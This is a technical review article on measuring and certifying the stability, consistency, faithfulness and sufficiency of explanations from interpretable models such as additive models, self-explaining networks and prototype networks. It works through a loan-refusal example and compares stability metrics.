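# Robustness and certification of explanations from intrinsically interpretable models

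## What counts as an explanation in an interpretable model?

An intrinsically interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. A decision tree, for example, predicts by testing one condition after another, so the conditions an input met both determine the prediction and explain it. Linear models, additive models, prototype networks and concept bottleneck models share this design. Advocates of such models recommend them especially for medicine, criminal justice and lending, where someone may have to justify an individual decision to the person it affects.

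The model's design determines where the explanation comes from, but it does not guarantee that the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly or a developer retrains the model, or that the facts in the explanation are enough to produce the prediction. Some researchers have tested these properties on samples of inputs, and others have looked for ways to prove them.

Consumer lending shows why this matters. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, quote the official interpretation of the rule, under which the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. (The federal regulator withdrew its 2022 guidance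 on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but the duty to give accurate reasons stayed in force.) The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the refusal letter is mostly a list of factors. If the largest factors in the model's calculation change, the letter changes too, even if the loan is still refused.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

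A separate method computes a post-hoc explanation after training, for a model without a built-in explanation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list the methods in routine use, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one input; SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features; and saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image.

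In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations of black-box models. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. An approximation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Even where an explanation matches the model's predictions, it can misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model of reoffending uses only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule that mentions race could closely reproduce the model's predictions while describing a calculation the model never performs. Rudin therefore recommends models whose explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes" because they are that computation.

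Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, put the same point in symbols. A post-hoc method *e* works on the output of a separate model *f*, whereas in an intrinsically interpretable model *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the explanation as "inseparable from the computation itself". A separate name, the *explanation map*, is still useful for the function that takes an input to its explanation while the trained model stays fixed, because the equation *e* = *f* does not show that two inputs can receive the same decision but different explanations.

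Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example was attention, the weights by which a language model combines the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them. There is also no agreed test for whether a model is intrinsically interpretable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, observe that the usual standard is "we know it when we see it", and they propose a criterion under which a large regression model might fail and a sparse neural network might pass.

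People who accept Rudin's argument often also believe that interpretable models resist accidental errors and deliberate manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, point out that nobody had comprehensively verified this. Rudin's argument does not support this belief, because it concerns one input and one fixed model. Evaluation has also been patchy. A review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, and that some authors skipped evaluation because they considered their architecture inherently interpretable.

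### What each family computes and what the user sees

A linear model computes *f*(*x*) = θ₀ + θ₁*x*₁ + … + θₙ*x*ₙ, and the user sees the weights θᵢ or the products θᵢ*x*ᵢ. Each product is a *relevance score*, which measures how much one feature (or, in other families, one concept or prototype) contributes to a prediction. A decision tree sends the input down a series of threshold tests to a leaf, and the user sees the path. Rule lists are closely related to decision trees. Rudin describes one that predicts rearrest from three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences, about as accurately as a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors.

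Additive models keep the sum and let each term be a curve:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here *g* is a fixed link function, such as the logistic link that converts a probability into a score. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the explainable boosting machine, which learns each curve from many small trees, one feature at a time, and can add terms for pairs of features. At prediction time, each curve acts as a lookup table, and the model adds up one contribution per feature. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trees with one small neural network per feature. In both cases the user sees the plotted curves and, for a single case, a sorted bar chart of contributions. The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on some tabular data. On a credit-score dataset from the company FICO, Agarwal and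 colleagues measured an average error of 3.49 for their model, 3.32 for an unrestricted deep network and 4.34 for linear regression. They call the curves an "exact description" of the computation, but note that the model is only as readable as its features.

Self-explaining networks go a step further and let the weights depend on the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, write the model as

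*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ θᵢ(*x*) *h*ᵢ(*x*)

where *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the degree to which concept *i* is present and θᵢ(*x*) is its relevance score. Neural networks usually compute the relevance scores, and can compute the concepts as well. The explanation is by definition the set of pairs (*h*ᵢ(*x*), θᵢ(*x*)), which the user sees as a bar chart beside training examples that illustrate each concept. The formula alone guarantees very little. If two concepts both have the value 1, the relevance scores (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) give the same prediction and opposite explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any deep network, so they add a training penalty that pushes θ to vary slowly.

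Prototype networks classify an image by its resemblance to parts of training images. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), first uses a convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of vectors, one per patch. It measures the squared distance *d*² from each patch vector to each stored prototype **p**ⱼ and converts it into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *a*)), where *a* is a small constant. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, then computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class. Training replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from its class, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. The user sees the matching region of the new image, the prototype's picture, the similarity and the weight. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to a prototype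 of that species' head and 1.447 to one of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

A concept bottleneck model has two stages, *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* predicts concepts that people have named in advance and *f* predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 10 clinical variables, such as bone spurs, to grade knee X-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify birds. The user sees the predicted concepts and can edit them to see how the predicted label would change. Koh and colleagues note that such edits are meaningful only to the extent that the predicted concepts agree with the true ones.

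Prototype and concept models share a layout. An encoder turns the input into internal numbers, a middle layer turns those into prototype or concept scores, and a simple classifier combines the scores. Only the last step is readable. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, but the third depends on the encoder, which is an ordinary deep network. Nauta and Seifert accept that the reasoning from prototypes to classes is correct by design, but they do not say the same of the image patch shown for each prototype, because a separate step converts the prototype's internal vector into that patch.

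### One refusal, four ways for its explanation to fail

Suppose a lender uses an additive model, refuses every application whose contributions total more than zero, and names the two largest contributions in the refusal letter.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | – | −0.6 | fixed |
| Debt as a share of income | 41% | +0.9 | −0.8 to +1.3 |
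| Length of credit history | 24 months | +0.7 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 3 | +0.3 | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| Income | $52,000 | −0.4 | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| **Total** | | **+0.9** | |

The letter lists debt and credit history. The application could change, as could the data or random seed used in training, and someone with access could alter the trained weights directly.

*Stability* means that the explanation changes little when the input changes little; researchers usually measure it as the ratio of the two changes. Suppose the credit-history curve drops from +0.7 at 24 months to +0.1 at 25. An applicant who waits a month has a total of +0.3 and still gets a refusal, but the reasons in the letter are now debt and inquiries. Agarwal and colleagues found sharp jumps like this in real data and designed a network unit whose output can change greatly with a tiny change in input, so that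 their curves could fit these jumps. *Robustness* is stability against the worst change within a stated range, including one that an adversary picks.

*Consistency* is agreement between explanations across training runs, data samples or equally accurate models. People with heavy debts also tend to apply for credit often, so the data may not determine how much each factor contributes. A second training run might assign +0.2 to debt and +1.0 to inquiries. The total is again +0.9, but the letter now lists inquiries and credit history. Rudin calls the set of models with close to the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*, and observes that when it is large, a small change to the data can yield a completely different model that is just as accurate.

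*Faithfulness* means that the explanation matches what drives the prediction. The contributions in the table are faithful because the model only adds them. Suppose the lender replaces the income entry with a concept, "irregular earnings", which a neural network scores from bank statements. If that score also carries information about the applicant's neighbourhood, the letter may cite irregular earnings when the neighbourhood changed the decision. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this kind of leakage as a known weakness of concept models that pass on real-valued scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

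An explanation is *sufficient* if the facts it lists fix the prediction for every allowed value of the remaining features. Debt and credit history are not sufficient. Together with the base value they give +1.0, but the most favourable income and inquiries would subtract 1.7 and turn the refusal into an approval. If the explanation also includes the applicant's income, the total cannot fall below +0.4, and the refusal is certain. Income counted in the applicant's favour, so it would not appear in a list of reasons against the applicant, but without it the explanation does not guarantee the refusal.

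Researchers sometimes infer one of these properties from another. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar cases if and only if its reasoning is similar, which makes an unstable explanation unfaithful. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, adopt a framework in which stability is a precondition of faithfulness. Inferring unfaithfulness from instability is reasonable for an approximation whose accuracy nobody can check directly. It fails for the additive model because the model's curve drops at 25 months, so a smoother explanation would be more stable but less faithful. It also fails for retraining, where the two runs give different explanations because the resulting models calculate differently.

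Faithfulness has no single measure. Shanklin and colleagues compared three common ones. The first measures how well relevance scores predict changes in the output when the input changes, the second measures how far the output falls when the listed features are removed, and the third measures how far it falls when only those features remain. The literature calls the third "sufficiency", but it is a measured drop in score and not a guarantee. Any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the explanations, since a reader can take a list of features as those the prediction depends on or as those that are enough to produce it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) narrows the definition of faithfulness by requiring that relevance scores predict the effects of stated interventions within a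 tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for those interventions.

Even when every number is exact, an explanation depends on the choice of comparison. Agarwal and colleagues centre each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so each contribution is measured relative to the average case. The official interpretation of the US lending rule allows lenders to compare an applicant with either all applicants or those who only just passed, and these comparisons can produce different principal reasons from the same model.

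None of these properties concerns the world outside the model. Oh and Jin stress that a faithful explanation matches the model, but the model may not work the way the phenomenon does. For example, an explanation of a lender's model can be stable and faithful even if the model is wrong about who repays.

Terminology varies between authors. Nauta and Seifert, for instance, use "correctness" for faithfulness and "continuity" for stability, and their "consistency" includes the requirement that identical inputs receive identical explanations.

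### Testing a property and proving it

Any statement about small changes must specify a *perturbation set*, the set of changed inputs over which someone tests or proves a property. This set often contains all inputs within a distance ε of the original. An *adversarial example* is a member of the set chosen deliberately because it changes the model's output. Someone can also search the set for an input that changes the explanation but not the prediction. For example, a lender that preferred not to cite credit history could process the application a month later.

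Merry and colleagues distinguish experimental evidence about a model from mathematical evidence. Experiments show that a statement is consistent with the behaviour observed so far, but an unusual input may still contradict it. A mathematical derivation shows that the statement must hold. A *certificate* is mathematical evidence, a computed proof that a stated property holds for every member of a stated set. A *statistical certificate* is weaker because it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. A *verifier* is a program that proves or refutes a property of a network over a whole set of inputs.

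Verification is easy in the loan case because there are few applications to check. Let the perturbation set contain every application whose credit history is within one month of 24 months and which is otherwise identical, and suppose the curve's value is +0.7 at 23 months as well. The three applications, at 23, 24 and 25 months, have totals of +0.9, +0.9 and +0.3, so all are certain to be refused. However, the letter does not always name debt and credit history, as the application with 25 months shows. An image classifier is harder to verify because even a small ε admits far too many images to check one by one. The verifier has to compute bounds on the values inside the network that hold for all of these images at once. If the bounds are too loose, it may fail to prove a property that is true.

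## How is the stability of relevance scores measured?

It is hard to prove that a neural network's explanation holds for every nearby input, so researchers usually measure its stability on a limited number of inputs. Most use or modify the measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed when they introduced self-explaining networks. These networks compute new relevance scores for each input, so the scores can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a condition that limits these differences, a training penalty that encourages the network to satisfy it, and a way to estimate how unstable a trained model still is.

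### The condition on relevance scores

The condition is that the relevance scores θ must be *locally difference-bounded* by the concepts *h*. For every input *x*₀ there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number *L* such that

‖θ(*x*) − θ(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖ whenever ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ < δ

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Close to *x*₀, then, the relevance scores move at most *L* times as far as the concepts do. Both δ and *L* may vary from one input to another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a single *L* for all inputs too restrictive for real data, and they wanted agreement only between neighbours.

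The condition resembles *Lipschitz continuity*, the standard mathematical limit on how fast a function can change, but a Lipschitz bound would compare the change in θ with the change in *x*. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the change in *h* instead because the user reads the model as linear in its concepts, with the relevance scores as coefficients. The coefficients must therefore stay the same when a small change to an image leaves every concept unchanged, but they may change a lot when a tiny change to the image changes the concepts a lot. A later attack on these networks exploited this freedom. When the concepts are the raw features, so that *h*(*x*) = *x*, the condition becomes ordinary local Lipschitz continuity.

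### The training penalty

It is hard to impose this condition directly during training, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive a substitute from the chain rule. Suppose the relevance scores were constants. The prediction would then depend on *x* only through the concepts *z* = *h*(*x*), and its slopes would satisfy

∇ₓ*f* = ∇_z *f* · *J*ₕ(*x*)

Here ∇ₓ*f* contains the slopes of the prediction with respect to the input features, ∇_z *f* contains its slopes with respect to the concepts, and the matrix *J*ₕ contains the slopes of each concept with respect to each feature. In a linear model the slope with respect to a concept is that concept's coefficient, so θ(*x*) ought to equal ∇_z *f*. Putting θ in its place gives an equation that a well-behaved model should nearly satisfy, and the penalty is the amount by which the model misses it:

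penalty = ‖∇ₓ*f*(*x*) − θ(*x*)ᵀ*J*ₕ(*x*)‖

Training minimises the sum of the classification error, a term for the quality of the learned concepts, and λ times this penalty. A larger λ puts more weight on stability.

Suppose a model with one feature has *h*(*x*) = 2*x* and relevance score θ(*x*) = 3 + *x*, so its prediction is *f*(*x*) = 2*x*(3 + *x*). At *x* = 1, the slope of the prediction is 10. If the relevance score stayed fixed at its current value of 4, the slope would be 4 × 2 = 8. The penalty is the difference, 2, which is the part of the slope caused by the relevance score changing with *x*.

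With several concepts, the product rule turns the penalty into ‖Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*x*)∇θᵢ(*x*)‖. This is zero when the relevance scores stay constant, but also when their changes cancel in the sum. For instance, if two concepts both stay at 1, their scores can change from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9) without penalty, although this violates the condition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the penalty a proxy. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) describes their approach as optimising stability indirectly and adds that the penalty works only for networks with this structure.

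### The local Lipschitz estimate

To measure the stability of a trained model, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the neighbour *x*′ that gives the largest ratio:

*L̂*(*x*) = max ‖θ(*x*) − θ(*x*′)‖ / ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖

This is the *local Lipschitz estimate*, and a higher value means a less stable explanation. For LIME, SHAP and other methods that explain raw inputs, the method's output replaces θ, and *x* replaces *h*.

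One version of the estimate searches the points within distance ε of *x*. A self-explaining network is differentiable from end to end, so the search can follow the gradient towards points that give worse stability estimates, much as attackers do to construct adversarial examples. LIME and SHAP do not allow this, and each trial requires a new round of model fitting. For these methods, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial point based on earlier results.

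The other version considers only members of a finite dataset that lie within ε of *x*. It suits categorical data, where a slightly altered category has no meaning, and it takes almost no computation. It is also weaker, because the dataset may not contain the nearby points where the relevance scores change most.

Suppose an input has three known neighbours within ε = 0.1. A and B belong to the dataset, and a search found C.

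| Neighbour | Distance from input | Change in concepts (length) | Change in relevance scores (length) | Scores ÷ concepts | Scores ÷ input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | (0.06, 0.08) (0.10) | (0.03, −0.04) (0.05) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.08 | (0.03, −0.04) (0.05) | (0.12, −0.16) (0.20) | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.05 | (0.006, 0.008) (0.01) | (0.06, −0.08) (0.10) | 10 | 2 |

The dataset version gives 4 and the search gives 10. C has the highest ratio even though B's relevance scores changed twice as much, because C's concepts barely changed. Dividing by the change in the input would make B the worst neighbour instead. The estimate can fall below the true maximum, since a longer search might find a ratio above 10, but it can never exceed it.

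*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), a companion paper on post-hoc explanations, says that a reasonable value for the stability estimate depends on the application, and uses the estimate only to compare methods.

### What the experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested self-explaining networks on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, on tabular datasets from the UCI repository, and on COMPAS, a set of records with risk scores for reoffending. They limited the search to 40 evaluations per input for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for every other post-hoc method. They used gradients for their own networks. The self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods.

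A search with 40 trials is likely to miss some bad neighbours, which would make LIME look more stable than it is, so the unequal search probably does not explain this result. Random sampling may explain part of the gap. LIME and SHAP estimated their scores from 100 random samples, so two runs on the same input could differ, and dividing that difference by a very small distance produces a large ratio. The choice of denominator also matters. In the tabular models the concepts were the raw features, so all methods had the same denominator. On MNIST the network learned its concepts, so its ratios are not on the same scale as those of methods that explain pixels.

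Individual cases show the instability of post-hoc methods more directly. Adding faint noise to one MNIST digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for an image close to a photograph of a bull mastiff but with a different explanation. They found an almost indistinguishable image with a remarkably different saliency map, although the classifier's probability was 0.7307 instead of 0.7308. They ran this search on only a few photographs because repeating it across a dataset of large images would have taken too much computation.

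The penalty caused little loss of accuracy in the original experiments. On MNIST, the network reached 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, λ = 1. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, though the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it also discouraged overfitting. With default settings, their COMPAS model scored 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

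An independent reproduction by Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had less favourable results. They rebuilt the method from the paper as a graduate student project because the public code was unofficial and seemed to contain a major bug. They came close to the original accuracy, with 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. But as they strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell significantly more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense. They warned against treating their results as a refutation, since many factors affect such experiments. Still, the claim that enforcing stability lowers MNIST accuracy by less than half a percentage point continues to rest on the original work.

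In a report published by NeurIPS (2018), one of the paper's reviewers raised the more basic objection that the relevance scores come from an opaque neural network, so the design "just moves the uninterpretability". Stable scores do not answer this objection, because they do not show why the network assigned them. The stability condition also covers only a very small region around an input, whereas a user may want to know how the input compares with the rest of the data.

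*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses this method. It trains a network with the same penalty and measures how stable the network's relevance scores are when the concepts change.

### Comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour

The local Lipschitz estimate counts every change in an explanation as instability, even one that faithfully follows a change in the model's behaviour. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, a different group from the one behind neural additive models, raised this objection and proposed three alternatives. Each takes the percentage change in the explanation and divides it by a different quantity:

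- *Relative input stability* divides by the percentage change in the input.
- *Relative representation stability* divides by the percentage change in the model's internal values, such as the outputs of a hidden layer.
- *Relative output stability* divides by the change in the model's output score before the model converts it to a label.

Each metric is the largest ratio among neighbours with the same predicted label, with a small minimum on the denominator to prevent division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

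The drop in the lending model's credit-history curve, from +0.7 at 24 months to +0.1 at 25, shows how the choice of denominator affects the result. The original estimate is 0.6 if the lender records history in months and 7.2 if it records history in years. Relative input stability is 20.6 in either unit, because the contribution fell by 86% while the input rose by 4.2%. The explanation changed abruptly because the model's output did. The total also fell by 0.6, so relative output stability is only 0.86/0.6, or 1.4.

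Relative output stability also detects the opposite case, in which two relevance scores swap values while the prediction stays the same. The denominator then shrinks to its minimum and the ratio becomes very large. But the ratio also becomes very large for a faithful explanation when two real effects cancel. If an applicant's debt contribution rises by 0.3 and the inquiries contribution falls by 0.3, the additive model's explanation is correct about both changes but still scores very poorly. Measuring changes as percentages also exaggerates changes in small contributions, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a change of 200%.

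Agarwal and colleagues proved that the three measures limit one another. For example, relative input stability cannot exceed relative representation stability multiplied by a constant that reflects how fast the hidden layer can change. On a dataset of incomes, this upper limit averaged about 3.3 times the measured value. They also compared six explanation methods and a random control on three tabular datasets, using 100 test inputs and 50 noisy copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures. Testing 50 random copies is weaker than a directed search, so the true maximum instability may be much higher than the values measured.

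The original estimate is still common despite the objection. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses it to evaluate explanations for vision transformers, which are image models, but notes that the estimate can give a correct explanation a bad score. The paper also describes an alternative, Local Surrogate Stability (Xu-Darme and colleagues, 2023), which treats the explanation as a linear approximation of the model near the input and takes the model's behaviour into account.

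Whether an explanation should be as unstable as its model depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer debugging a model may want the explanation to show every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data may need an explanation that leaves out the erratic influences and is more stable than the model.

### Smooth predictors and stable explanations

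A related line of work asks how far the smoothness of a predictor determines the stability of its explanations. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, start from a condition that allows exceptions. A predictor is *probabilistically Lipschitz* if, for two inputs drawn at random from the data and no more than a distance *r* apart,

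P(|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖) ≥ 1 − α

so a fraction α of neighbouring pairs may break the limit. They define an explainer's *astuteness* in the same way, as the probability that the explanations of two neighbours differ by at most *K* times the distance between the inputs.

For SHAP, they prove that a predictor with constant *L* gives astute explanations with *K* = 2√*n* · *L*, where *n* is the number of features and distances are Euclidean. A SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between the output with a feature and the output without it. When the input moves, each output changes by at most *L* times the distance, so their difference changes by at most twice that. The weights add up to 1, so the same limit applies to the average. Combining *n* such scores into one vector multiplies the limit by at most √*n*. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, *K* is 56*L*, so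 the bound on changes in the explanation is 56 times the bound on changes in the prediction.

The proof also requires the predictor to be smooth on inputs with some features blanked out, because SHAP evaluates the predictor on them. Such inputs may be rare or absent in the data, so the probability guaranteed for the explanation can be lower than 1 − α.

Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong, weak or no limit on its Lipschitz constant, and stronger limits gave more stable explanations. Measured astuteness always exceeded the predicted minimum, often by a wide margin, and they acknowledge that the bound could be tighter. To estimate smoothness, they set *r* to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours. This is a much looser standard of closeness than an imperceptible change to an image.

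*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is also stable. The SHAP values for an input add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so if every value changes only slightly between two inputs, the prediction can change by no more than the sum of those changes.

These results do not carry over to self-explaining networks. SHAP computes its scores from the predictor's outputs alone, so a smooth predictor limits how fast they can change. The relevance scores in a self-explaining network can change even while the output stays constant, because the changes can cancel out. In an additive model, changing one feature changes the total only through that feature's curve, so a limit *L* on how fast the total can change also applies to each curve. The full list of contributions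 then obeys the same limit *L*, without the factor of 2√*n*.

Stability can also make an explanation more informative. A gradient describes the model's slope at one point and by itself reveals little about the surrounding region. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient explanation becomes informative, even for a very broad class of models, if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius.

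### Averages and rankings

Several measures from 2026 describe typical changes instead of the worst one. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) propose a score called CIES for business data. They add random noise in proportion to each feature's value, average the resulting changes in the explanation, and divide by the size of the original explanation. The score is 1 minus this ratio, with negative values set to zero, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Changes are weighted by feature importance, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, starting with the most important feature. With 20 features, the top five receive 63.5% of the weight. They prove that a small local Lipschitz constant guarantees a high CIES.

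In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) take the unweighted average of the change in relevance scores and report 1/(1 + average change) as their Explanation Reliability Index. Variants of the index cover noise, redundant features, retraining, shifts in the data and changes over time. The average is not relative to the size of the explanation, so multiplying every relevance score by ten lowers the index even though the pattern stays the same.

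Other measures use only the order of the features. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compares the top *K* features before and after adding noise or splitting the data differently. One of its measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a post-hoc method repeatedly on the same input and count how many of the top features keep clearly separate scores. This test is of little use for a fixed additive model, which gives the same contributions every time. Prototype networks, whose explanations are image regions, have separate scores for part consistency and part stability.

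The same model can seem much more stable under one measure than under another. The table applies the measures to the loan applicant with 24 months of credit history and the neighbours at 23 and 25 months. Only the move to 25 months changes a contribution.

| Measure | Result | More stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate, history in months | 0.6 | lower |
| Relative input stability | 20.6 | lower |
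| Relative output stability | 1.4 | lower |
| CIES, averaged over both neighbours | 0.90 | closer to 1 |
| Explanation Reliability Index, averaged over both neighbours | 0.77 | closer to 1 |
| Jaccard similarity of the two stated reasons, at 25 months | 0.33 | closer to 1 |

A CIES of 0.90 looks reassuring, yet one of the two neighbours would receive a refusal letter with a different second reason.

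## Why is a good stability score not a guarantee?

A self-explaining network can have a local Lipschitz estimate close to zero for every test input and still give explanations that users can't rely on. The search used to compute the estimate may have missed an input's worst neighbour, the score may not cover everything the user sees, and an explanation that hardly changes may still be incorrect.

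### What a search can miss

A search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound. For example, suppose a model has one feature, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. The relevance score is 0.5 everywhere except between 0.50025 and 0.50075, where it rises in a straight line to 1.5 at 0.5005 and falls back again. A developer checks 1,000 evenly spaced points from 0.001 to 1. The spike lies between two of these points, so every relevance score in the sample is 0.5, and the estimate for the input at 0.5 is 0. The true value is 2,000, because the relevance score is higher by 1 at 0.5005, a distance of only 0.0005.

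Testing random points would not reliably find the spike. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 of them all miss it, and a developer would need about 9,200 to have a 99% chance of hitting it. With many more features, random points would almost never land in such a region. Even a region that spans half the allowed range of every pixel in an MNIST image takes up only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the perturbation set. A search that follows gradients works better with many features, but here the relevance score is flat outside the spike, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

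A dispute about CLEVER, a method for estimating how large a change to an input a classifier can tolerate, concerned the same weakness. CLEVER measures the network's slope at random points near the input and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which this fails. In his example, each input value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches a network that is easy to fool. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it as highly robust.

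CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up 1/100,000 of a feature's range, 1,000 random samples miss them all 99% of the time. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect without warning the user. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example concerns predictions, but the argument applies equally to relevance scores.

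A better search algorithm cannot close the gap in general. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) studied networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, they proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate the local Lipschitz constant of every such network, even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their exact method can take exponential time, and they consider it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers, but it still returns a valid upper bound if stopped early. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so the constant may be much easier to approximate for a particular network.

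Even a verifier cannot settle every query. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes queries that a verifier proves, those it refutes with a counterexample, and those it cannot decide. Sampling can refute a query but cannot prove it.

*VeriX* (2022) compares sampling with proof for explanations meant to determine a prediction. It tests Anchors, a post-hoc method, by keeping the pixels in each explanation, overlaying them on 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 other images, and counting the explanation as robust if the prediction never changes. The paper's own method proves that the prediction holds for every change within ε, but it took about three minutes per MNIST digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign. An insufficient explanation of an additive model can also pass a sampling test.

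A stability score also depends on which inputs the developer tested. In their companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola plotted estimates for 100 test points per dataset. Even if a perfect search found no unstable explanations at 100 randomly chosen inputs, up to 3% of all inputs could still have them, at 95% confidence.

### Changing the concepts instead of the relevance scores

Users of a self-explaining network see both the concepts *h* and the relevance scores θ, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability ratio counts only changes in θ as instability.

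A network has two concepts and constant relevance scores θ = (1, 1). A small change to the input moves the concepts from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The output is 1 both times, but the share attributed to the first concept falls from 90% to 10%. The relevance scores do not change, so the ratio is 0/1.13 = 0, the best possible score.

Dividing by the change in *h* can improve the stability score when the concepts are less stable. If the relevance scores move by 0.2, the ratio is 2 when the concepts move by 0.1 but only 0.18 when they move by 1.13. The ratio also depends on the units. If a developer multiplied every concept by 10 and divided every relevance score by 10, the products θᵢ*h*ᵢ and the predictions would stay the same, but the ratio would fall by a factor of 100.

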